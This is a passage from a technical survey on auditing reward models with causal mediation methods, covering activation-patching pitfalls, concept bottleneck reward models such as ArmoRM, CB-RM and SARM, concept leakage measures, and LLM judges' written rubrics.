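Even a selective and complete edit can produce activations that no text would produce. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both of which lie on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single entries between enough pairs of activations will produce some outside the normal region unless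 that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also examined patching with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction until patching it produces the desired output. With all three, the edited activations differed from normal ones by more than normal ones differ among themselves.

Such divergence can be harmless, for example if an auditor set length to 1,000 in the three-entry model. More generally, an unusual activation just before the head cannot trigger a new computation (setting aside any final normalization) because the head is linear, but one in an earlier layer can.

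Grant and colleagues construct an example with four activations and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means the input belongs to class A. The experimenter takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

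| Input | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit changes the classification from B to A, as intended, but it does so through $u_3$, which is inactive for every real input. Grant and colleagues call this a pernicious divergence. The result provides no evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A.

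One of their safeguards is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between real class A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations. It scores 0, so the effect disappears. But no input produces this point either, and both real class A inputs score above 0. A null result after this correction therefore doesn't prove that the concept has no effect, and the same caution applies to ablation with an average value.

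An edit can also look harmless on some inputs and change the output on others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class and a context number. When that number is below 0.75, the network assigns the edited input to class A. Between 0.75 and 1, it assigns the edited input to the third class, although no unedited input would switch to that class in this range. Testing a patch only on mathematics prompts could miss a problem of this kind.

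To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the patching direction. The penalty pulls each edited activation toward the average of real activations that have the intended concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. The researchers warn that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

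### Pathways that only the patch uses

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a patch along the sum of two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The value along the dormant direction could change the output but is the same for both inputs. The patch uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the value along the dormant one.

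Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, so the input reaches the output through $h_3$. Suppose an experimenter patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Patching $h_3$ would also give 5, so the experimenter cannot tell from the output alone which direction the network uses.

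Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the two names, and measured how far patching reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the lead is gone, and a larger one means the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

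| Where they patched | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP depended heavily on a part that the MLP's output weights ignore, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model. The direction in the running total passed both comparisons. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the running total, since every component's output has to pass through it.

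In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that genuine representations often contain a disconnected part too, because nothing forces activations to vary only in ways that later weights use. When they remove the disconnected part of $h_3$ itself in the copying network and patch from input 5 into input 1, the network outputs 1.8 instead of 5.

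That figure depends on scale, because the patching vector is shorter than 1. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5 for both $h_3$ and the supposedly illusory direction. The network has only one output, so only one direction remains after the removal, whichever direction the experimenter started with. The same holds for the scalar head of a reward model. Just before the head, this test copies the other response's score every time, so it cannot distinguish a good concept direction from a bad one. The test can be informative only where later layers use many directions, as in GPT-2's MLP.

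Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, and a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% in its lead over the other name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the lead is a lot for one component, since several such components together would change the answer. This objection carries less weight for reward models, because the score is the outcome and a change in it is meaningful even if no ranking flips. A second objection does apply to reward models. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting.

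The deeper disagreement is about what the copying network computes. Patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching $h_3$ raises it by 4. Wu and colleagues point out that one can therefore describe the network as computing $x - x + x$ instead of $x$. Makelov and colleagues accept that no mathematical definition of a true explanation rules out this description, but they think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models. The effect in the random MLP supports Makelov and colleagues, because training cannot have put a name-order mechanism there.

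### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the whole state gives a reference that needs no training. In the three-entry example, replacing all of the concise response's activations with the wordy one's leaves the score at 2.0. Patching only the mixed direction adds 1.11, so patching everything else must subtract 1.11.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole in this way, at least approximately for small changes. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the remaining directions must therefore move the output in the opposite direction. On a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual DAS training rewards larger effects without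 limit. Training the direction to match the actual total effect instead removed most of the excess.

A concept's true effect can exceed that of the whole state when another concept offsets it, so an excess does not always mean that the direction is wrong. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor can use responses that differ in only one concept, like the pair in the three-entry example, so that no other concept can cancel the effect.

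### Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network implements a simpler algorithm. For a reward model, the algorithm might be "rate helpfulness, rate length, then combine them". Researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that translates the activations into new variables, and assign some of these variables to the algorithm's ratings. They then swap one rating between two inputs, in both the network and the algorithm, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the outputs agree.

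*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always give different activations and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. A flexible enough map can then identify the inputs from the activations and send each swapped state to activations that make the network give the required answer, so the experimenter attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

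Their experiments came close to this extreme. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, so a perfect match doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, accuracy with linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely, rising as the model learned the task. Testing on sentences with names absent from training also helped, because the nonlinear maps failed on them. An ordinary held-out set with familiar names had not exposed the problem.

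*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps can fail as well. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron is connected to nothing, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But intervening along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number makes the subject's gender appear to decide between "is" and "are". The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found real ones with DAS in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

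The mixed direction (2, 0, 3) has the same structure. Its length component distinguishes the two responses, and its helpfulness component changes the score. Unlike the dormant direction in the copying network, helpfulness is active in normal use, so looking for unusual pathways would not reveal the error.

### When the score does not move

Interventions can also miss a real mediator. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues in which removing a component of a language model caused later components to take over its function. Because these normally inactive backups can keep the output unchanged, an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the removed component did nothing.

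Suppose a rewrite adds a useful step, so that $x$ goes from 0 to 1. A main component outputs $M = x$. A backup outputs $B = \max(0, x - M)$, so it responds only if the main component fails. The score is $M + B$.

| Run | $M$ | $B$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite, $M$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original, $M$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite, $M$ set to 0 and $B$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

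Removing $M$ from the rewrite doesn't change the score, so the indirect effect measured there is zero. Restoring $M$ in the original raises the score by 1, so Pearl's version of the indirect effect equals the total effect. The zero correctly predicts what would happen if a developer disabled $M$, but it wrongly implies that $M$ did not produce the rewrite's score. The test in the last row identifies the component that produced the score by preventing the backup from reacting.

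Restoration tests can also miss a component that affects the score. If the score rises only when two components both detect the step, removing either one lowers the score, but restoring one without the other does not raise it. An auditor therefore needs to test both removal and restoration.

An incomplete edit can produce the same null result without any backup, because later layers can recover the concept from whatever remains. This could be why CIRM barely changed how often FsfairX chose the longer response. Measuring how complete the edit was and then fixing a wider set of neurons would help test this explanation.

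### Checks for an internal intervention

These checks apply to any patch or ablation that an auditor wants to use as evidence of mediation.

- Move the activations by the same distance in random directions. Matching the distance matters because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction usually has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given difference between responses, so an ordinary patch along it would barely change anything. For a learned direction, also repeat the entire search with a concept that should not matter, such as whether the response starts with a vowel. If the search finds a "mediator" for that too, it is creating effects rather than finding them.
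- Measure how far the edited activations lie from those of real responses, and compare this with the distances among real responses. Nadaf's library does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary little. It labels a distant patch pernicious if its effect is large, but a real mediator can also have a large effect, so the auditor should check whether units that are silent on real text become active.
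- Use validation probes to measure completeness for the target concept and selectivity for others, including at least helpfulness, length, confidence and formatting. The probes' training data should contain these concepts in independent combinations.
- Patch the whole state at the same place, using pairs of responses that differ only in the target concept. If the learned direction has a much larger effect than the whole state, do not attribute the excess to the concept.
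- Remove the concept from responses that have it, and restore it in responses that lack it. If the two results disagree, repeat the removal while holding suspected backups at their normal values.
- Test the direction on kinds of prompts that played no part in finding it, and run the same search on a copy of the reward model with random weights. A result that is equally strong in the random copy is not evidence about what the reward model learned.

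## Reward models built to score through concepts

An ordinary reward model has no part labelled "helpfulness", so an auditor has to search its activations for one and may find the wrong thing. Some developers avoid this search by building the concepts in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a value for each concept, then computes the score from those values alone. By design, the response's direct effect on the score is zero and its joint indirect effect through the concept values equals its total effect, so no experiment is needed to confirm this. However, the design does not guarantee that the values measure the concepts they are named after. A value labelled "helpfulness" could partly measure length, even if it carried all of the response's effect on the score.

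Three reward models follow this plan more or less closely: ArmoRM; CB-RM, the concept bottleneck reward model of Laguna and colleagues; and SARM, from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Path from response to score | What could bypass a given named concept |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 predicted ratings, with weights that depend on the prompt | ratings of general quality, among others |
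| CB-RM | ten predicted concept values, with weights that depend on the prompt | the other nine concepts |
| SARM | up to 192 active features out of 65,536, with fixed weights | features that nobody has named, among others |

### ArmoRM: ratings and a gate

Wang and colleagues started from a finished reward model based on Llama-3 8B and froze its weights. They recorded $h$ for responses that people or language models had already rated, and fitted a linear regression that predicts 19 ratings from it. Each predicted rating is therefore a linear probe, except that here the score depends on it. A small network called the gate reads the activations at the end of the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The score is

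$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verb}}),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight for prompt $x$, $r_i$ is a predicted rating and $r_{\text{verb}}$ is the predicted verbosity. Most of the ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the corrected rating uncorrelated with it on a reference data set, UltraFeedback. Like the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues criticize, this removes an association in one data set and may not remove the effect of length.

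The prompt comes before the response, so the gate gives the same weights to any two answers to the same prompt. Suppose that, for the tablecloth question, the weights are 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.3 on correctness and 0.2 on an overall score, and that every $\lambda_i$ is 0.5. Response A's predicted ratings are higher than B's by 0.15 on helpfulness, 0.05 on correctness, 0.20 on the overall score and 0.20 on verbosity. A's reward is then 0.03 higher, with helpfulness contributing 0.075, correctness 0.015, the overall score 0.040 and verbosity −0.100. These indirect effects are exact because, for a given prompt, the score is linear in the ratings, which leaves no interaction to divide among the concepts.

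The 0.040 figure is the weak point. Four of the 19 ratings name no particular quality: an overall score, an "overall quality" rating, and the general verdicts of two automatic judges. Anything that improves a judge's opinion of an answer, such as a confident tone, can influence the score through these ratings without affecting helpfulness. ArmoRM also has two helpfulness ratings, one from data rated by 200 annotators in the United States and the other from data rated by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters followed different rubrics. A claim that "helpfulness" mediates ArmoRM's scores should specify which rating.

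The gate matters more in conversations with several turns, because the prompt then includes the assistant's earlier answers, which can change the weights. The gate is also an ordinary neural network, and its weights come with no explanation.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on, so scoring through ratings didn't reduce accuracy. But this is an easy test for a bottleneck to pass, because the general ratings can capture much of what the specific ones miss.

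### CB-RM: ten concepts and a choice of labels

Laguna and colleagues object to ArmoRM's repeated concepts, its uneven labels and the lack of tests of how accurately it predicts the concepts. Their model, CB-RM, uses ten concepts, none of them an overall grade: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o compared pairs of UltraFeedback responses on each concept. CB-RM predicts a mean and a variance for every concept value. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum with weights that depend on the prompt. Training minimizes preference and concept errors together, weighting them equally.

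Labelling every pair on every concept is expensive, so the researchers tested rules for choosing which labels to buy next. The best rule, expected information gain, picks the labels on which plausible versions of the model disagree most:

$$H\big[E\,p\big] - E\big[H[p]\big].$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a label, $E$ averages over versions of the model, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the least informative labels. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose faster with this rule than with random choice. A rule that combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward came second, and choosing by uncertainty alone made little difference.

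Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule, so models with less accurate concepts predicted preferences roughly as well as models with more accurate ones. This is surprising because Laguna and colleagues built the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concept labels. One explanation is that the concept values can carry information about preferences without accurately measuring the concepts they are named after.

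Because the labels were constructed, the experiment also cannot show how much accuracy a reward model loses by scoring through a bottleneck. The ten concepts contain everything needed to predict these preferences, which is unlikely to be true of real preferences. For example, the regression that Calderon and colleagues fitted to concept comparisons failed to predict about 30% of reward models' choices.

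### SARM: features first, names later

SARM needs no concept labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations halfway up a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. They then discarded the layers above, attached the autoencoder's encoder to the layers below, and put a linear head on top:

$$R = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The encoder sets all but the most active features $z_i$ to zero. The researchers trained the head and the lower layers on ordinary preference data while keeping the encoder frozen. Afterwards, they used GPT-4o to describe what the texts that activated each feature had in common.

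It is easy to trace how the features produce the score, but less certain that their names are accurate. A feature's meaning can change during training even if the encoder is frozen, because training changes the activations the encoder receives. Naming the features once training is finished avoids this problem, but each name still only summarizes a few texts. One of the three published examples for "Ethical considerations", a feature that raises the score, is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature often responds to polite closings, the model may be rewarding politeness rather than ethics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts, and they could not name every feature.

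On *RewardBench 2*, the larger SARM model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the pretrained encoder. The pretrained features therefore help, but a model can rank responses fairly well with features that had no meaning at the start, so accuracy is not evidence that the features' names are right.

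Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the head's weight on the feature most closely associated with safety. This had to change the score of every response that activated the feature, so the useful finding is which responses did. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for the remaining answers, a group that combined the rejected answers to safety prompts with all the answers from five other domains. A rise among the rejected answers would cast doubt on the feature's name, but combining them with the other domains could hide it.

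### When "helpfulness" contains length

Researchers call information in a predicted concept value beyond what the true concept contains leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's value for it, and $Y$ the outcome the model learns to predict, such as an annotator's verdict. $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information of $A$ and $B$, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

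$$\begin{aligned}
\text{task leakage:}\quad & I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)\\
\text{leakage between concepts:}\quad & I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a reward model computes its score as five times a single value, predicted helpfulness. Four kinds of response are equally common.

| Response | Predicted helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, long | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Helpful, short | 0.7 | 3.5 |
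| Unhelpful, long | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Unhelpful, short | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model identifies helpful responses with 100% accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5. But in this example, true helpfulness contains no information about length, while the predicted helpfulness value determines length exactly, so one bit has leaked between concepts. If the annotators approve only of responses that are both helpful and long, true helpfulness gives 0.31 bits of information about their verdict and the predicted value gives 0.81, so the task leakage is 0.50 bits.

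Suppose an auditor pads a short, helpful answer. Although the answer is no more helpful than before, its predicted helpfulness rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and its score from 3.5 to 4.5. The direct effect is exactly zero, and the natural indirect effect through "helpfulness" is exactly 1.0, or 100% of the total.

Joint training encourages this leakage. If two answers are equally helpful and annotators prefer the longer one, equal scores give a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69, while a one-point lead for the longer answer reduces it to 0.31. The model can produce that lead by encoding length in the answers' helpfulness values, and both values can stay on the correct side of 0.5. CB-RM's training allows this in principle, though its constructed preferences probably reduce the incentive. Laguna and colleagues mention the risk but do not measure leakage in their own bottleneck.

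ArmoRM's predicted ratings are less likely to pick up other features that predict preferences, because Wang and colleagues fitted them to ratings alone and trained only the gate on preferences. Length can still affect them through the frozen model, which had already been trained on preferences, or through the raters. If raters gave long answers higher marks for helpfulness, a model that reproduces those marks perfectly has no leakage by the definitions above, which treat the ratings as the truth, but its "helpfulness" label is still misleading.

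Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a single measure for the whole bottleneck:

$$I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C).$$

The leakage estimate compares two classifiers. One predicts the outcome from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is how much better the second classifier predicts the outcome. Tests used synthetic data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of built-in leakage. The estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage fell, most consistently with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. With little data, some estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be.

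In the four-response example, this measure also gives 0.50 bits. If the model had length as a second labelled concept, though, the true concepts would completely determine the annotators' verdict, and the measure would be zero even though the "helpfulness" value still revealed length. A low result therefore shows that the bottleneck as a whole adds little information about the outcome, but individual values may still encode something other than the concepts they are named after.

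### Side channels and the defence of leakage

Some models openly let extra information bypass the concepts through a side channel, a path that carries unlabelled numbers to the output. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's contents with values that do not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. In image tasks, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts contained all the information needed for the prediction.

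One reason is that a simple formula may be unable to combine the concepts correctly. Debot and Marra give the example of an outcome that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, which no weighted sum can represent. The model can compute the combination elsewhere and pass it through the side channel. ArmoRM would have a similar problem if annotators rewarded showing the working only when the answer was correct, because its score is a weighted sum for any given prompt. Adding more concepts would remove this cause of leakage only if one of them was the combination itself.

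Penalizing reliance on the side channel can reduce accuracy only slightly. For one model that classified photographs of faces, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair. An auditor could adapt the measure to ArmoRM by setting its four general ratings to their averages and counting how many preferences between responses stay the same.

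Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage altogether is the wrong goal. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the information in the concept labels must lose accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, a bird-classification task with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers did so 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts almost equally well.

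The leaky model was trained to do well when all its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. Its accuracy improved as users corrected its concepts. It also weighted the concepts much as the strict model did. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts it weighted most for a species were also in the strict model's top five. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while the same leaky design without this training shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

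Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each representation must split into a part $\bar C_i$ that represents the concept, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$. With $R$ for all the residuals together, and the subscript $-i$ for all concepts except $i$, the conditions are

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

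where $X$ is the input. The first says that the residuals supply whatever the concepts lack. The second says that the information about a concept that matters for the outcome is in the part that carries its name.

This is a good argument against hiding information inside concept values. If a reward model needs more information than its named concepts provide, an explicit residual is better for an audit, because the auditor can hold the residual fixed and measure its effect. The audit would then show the model's direct effect instead of a zero that depends on mislabelled values. In the four-response example, moving length into a residual would reduce the effect of padding through "helpfulness" from 1.0 to zero.

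But the argument is weaker for reward models than for bird classifiers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn shortcuts but sets the issue aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. Reinforcement learning trains the language model toward whatever the residual rewards, so shortcuts are a central concern. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while relying heavily on its side channel.

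### Training concepts with mediation losses

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis during training instead of afterwards. Its design, CCW-Net, converts a frozen network's activations into one vector $M_j$ per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how it is present. A head $f$ computes the output from these vectors alone.

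The training losses use three differences in output. $\Delta^0$ is the change when all the vectors go from zero to their actual values, and $\Delta^0_j$ is the change when only concept $j$ does. $\Delta^{\text{cf}}_j$ is the change when concept $j$'s vector is replaced by one typical of the opposite label, drawn from a separate model of how each concept's vectors vary. With $c_j = 1$ for concepts labelled present and $Y$ for the output of an expert, the losses are

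$$\begin{aligned}
\text{necessity} &= E\Big[\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\lVert\Delta^{\text{cf}}_j\rVert^2\Big]\\
\text{sufficiency} &= E\Big[\big\lVert f(0)+\sum_{j:\,c_j=1}\Delta^0_j - Y\big\rVert^2\Big]\\
\text{independence} &= E\Big[\big\lVert\Delta^0-\sum_j\Delta^0_j\big\rVert^2\Big]\\
\text{presence} &= E\Big[\sum_{j:\,c_j=1}\max\big(0,\ \beta\lVert\Delta^0\rVert-\lVert\Delta^0_j\rVert\big)^2\Big],
\end{aligned}$$

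where $\beta$ is 1 divided by the number of concepts present.

Suppose CCW-Net scores an answer labelled helpful and concise but not flattering. With all vectors at zero, the output is 0. The helpfulness vector alone gives 1.2, the conciseness vector 0.5 and the flattery vector 0.1. All three together give 2.0. The expert's score is 1.9.

- **Necessity:** setting flattery to "present" raises the output from 2.0 to 2.3, so the loss is 0.3² = 0.09.
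- **Sufficiency:** the two present concepts add up to 1.7 instead of 1.9, so the loss is 0.04.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions add up to 1.8 instead of 2.0, so the loss is also 0.04.
- **Presence:** each present concept should contribute at least half of 2.0. Conciseness falls short by 0.5, so the loss is 0.25.

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on controlling a simulated aircraft that follows another, driving a simulated car, and identifying birds. For the first two tasks, they compared it with CW-Net, an earlier design with one number per concept, and for the birds, with an ordinary concept bottleneck. The table shows what percentage of the measured effect on the output went through concepts labelled present.

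| Task | With the losses | Same design, no losses | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| Driving | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The losses added 6.4 points for the aircraft and 2.3 for driving, and in both cases the confidence intervals overlap. On driving, CCW-Net's error in imitating the expert was also 28 times CW-Net's (0.0419 compared with 0.0015), although both could complete the track.

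The bird result is less bad for the ordinary bottleneck than it looks, because the absent concepts dominated only by outnumbering the present ones. On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts were present in an image. If we divide each group's percentage by the number of concepts in it, a present concept had about ten times the effect of an absent one.

The strongest evidence for the losses comes from a placebo, an extra concept added to the aircraft task to see whether it would pick up an effect. The placebo carried 98.2% of the effect without the losses and still carried 28.2% with them, while concept accuracy and task error stayed about the same. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately even when its output hardly depends on them. Similarly, when Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a wider version of the aircraft model, the share of the effect going through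 present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, but concept accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

These shares do not show that each concept's vector represents only that concept. For the aircraft, the researchers compared similar situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving, and measured the effects of the concepts whose labels had not changed. If the vector for "nose ahead of the lead aircraft" also encoded climbing, it would change the output in this comparison. Because the "nose ahead" concept is present, that change would raise the reported percentage. Some of the change could be legitimate, since pilots may aim differently while climbing, but the measure cannot distinguish a legitimate change from leakage.

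Rountree and colleagues assume that their concepts cover the main factors behind the output and that the labels are adequate. The head receives only the concept vectors, so no hidden common cause can confound their effect on the output. The counterfactual vectors also have to be realistic for the given input. The resulting claims cover only how the vectors affect the output, not how the outside world affects the vectors.

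The CCW-Net paper did not test the method on reward models, and the losses would need changes first. The necessity loss penalizes any change in output when an absent concept becomes present, but a reward model should give a higher score when an unhelpful answer becomes helpful. Enforcing independence would remove the interactions that make the share mediated ambiguous, but the model could then no longer reward shown working only when the answer is correct. The sufficiency loss needs a target output, while preference data give only comparisons. The benefit may also depend on representing each concept as a vector. When each concept was a single number, as in ArmoRM and CB-RM, the losses changed the share by −0.9 points for the aircraft and 2.4 for driving.

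### Does the mediator deserve its name?

Testing a concept label means testing two links, from the text to the concept value and from the value to the score. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two interventions suited to these links. In confirmation, a person corrects a predicted concept value and leaves the input alone. In manipulation, a person edits the input so that the concept itself changes. In a bottleneck model, correcting a value with a non-zero weight always changes the score, so the useful test is whether the score changes in the right way.

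#### Correcting a value by hand

An auditor can take pairs of responses with careful human ratings, replace the model's predicted helpfulness with the human rating for each response, and recompute the scores. In the four-response example, the two helpful answers would both get a helpfulness value of 1 and a score of 5, so the long answer's one-point lead would disappear. That lead came from something in the predicted value that the raters did not count as helpfulness.

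To find out why a predicted concept value differs from the human rating, an auditor can subtract the rating from the prediction and check whether the difference correlates with length, tone or formatting. If it doesn't, ordinary prediction error is a more likely explanation than leakage of those properties. Human ratings that replace the predicted values also have to be on the model's own scale. ArmoRM's training data, for example, had ratings from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 10, which Wang and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1.

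If the concepts mean what their labels say, correcting them should also make the model agree with annotators more often. If agreement falls, the predicted values probably contained information about preferences that the true ratings lack, although noisy ratings could also lower agreement. Accuracy after correction can also reveal leakage in a model that seems to do well. When users corrected many of its concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky bird classifier was more accurate than the strict one could be with every concept correct, so it must have been using information other than the concepts.

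#### Pairs that differ in one rating

The other test starts from the text. The auditor collects pairs of responses to the same prompt whose human ratings differ on only one dimension, and records how much each predicted value differs within a pair. A good helpfulness value should differ when the helpfulness ratings do, and stay the same when only the verbosity ratings differ. In the example, it differs by 0.6 when only helpfulness does, and by 0.2 when only verbosity does. The unwanted difference is a third as large as the intended one, which is a good reason not to call the value "helpfulness" without qualification.

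HelpSteer, one of ArmoRM's training sets, has ratings on five dimensions, including helpfulness and verbosity, so it could supply such pairs. They may be scarce, because the ratings tend to rise and fall together. Rountree and colleagues had a similar shortage in the bird data, where they could not use their matching method because it required at least 100 examples on each side of a comparison.

Two responses with equal ratings can also differ in ways the ratings don't measure. The more helpful answer in a pair may sound more confident, for example, and none of the five dimensions covers confidence. If raters confuse length with helpfulness, matching on their ratings builds in the same confusion. Padding an answer is a partial check, because the padding should not change the answer's predicted helpfulness.

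Synthetic data offer more control. Skirzyński and colleagues generate fictional robots, shown as images, tables or written descriptions, from known combinations of body parts, and choose the rule that decides each robot's type. They therefore know which concepts matter and can vary one at a time. A comparable test for reward models would use responses with known amounts of useful content and padding, and preferences that follow a known rule. CB-RM's constructed preferences already follow a known rule, so comparing the model's learned weights with the rule's weights would show whether the model recovered the rule or only learned to reproduce its preferences.

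## Written rubrics and reasons as mediators

An LLM judge puts its concepts into words. It may fill in a checklist, give separate marks for accuracy and style, or describe an answer's strengths, and then state an overall score. An auditor can edit these words without searching the model's activations for a direction that represents a concept. But the judge can still see the answer when it writes the score, so the answer may affect the score without going through the written concepts.

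### Editing what a judge has written

A language model judge writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the judge fills in its checklist before giving a score, the score depends on the checklist as well as the question and answer. If it gives the score first, the explanation that follows cannot have caused the score. An auditor should therefore check the order before testing anything else.

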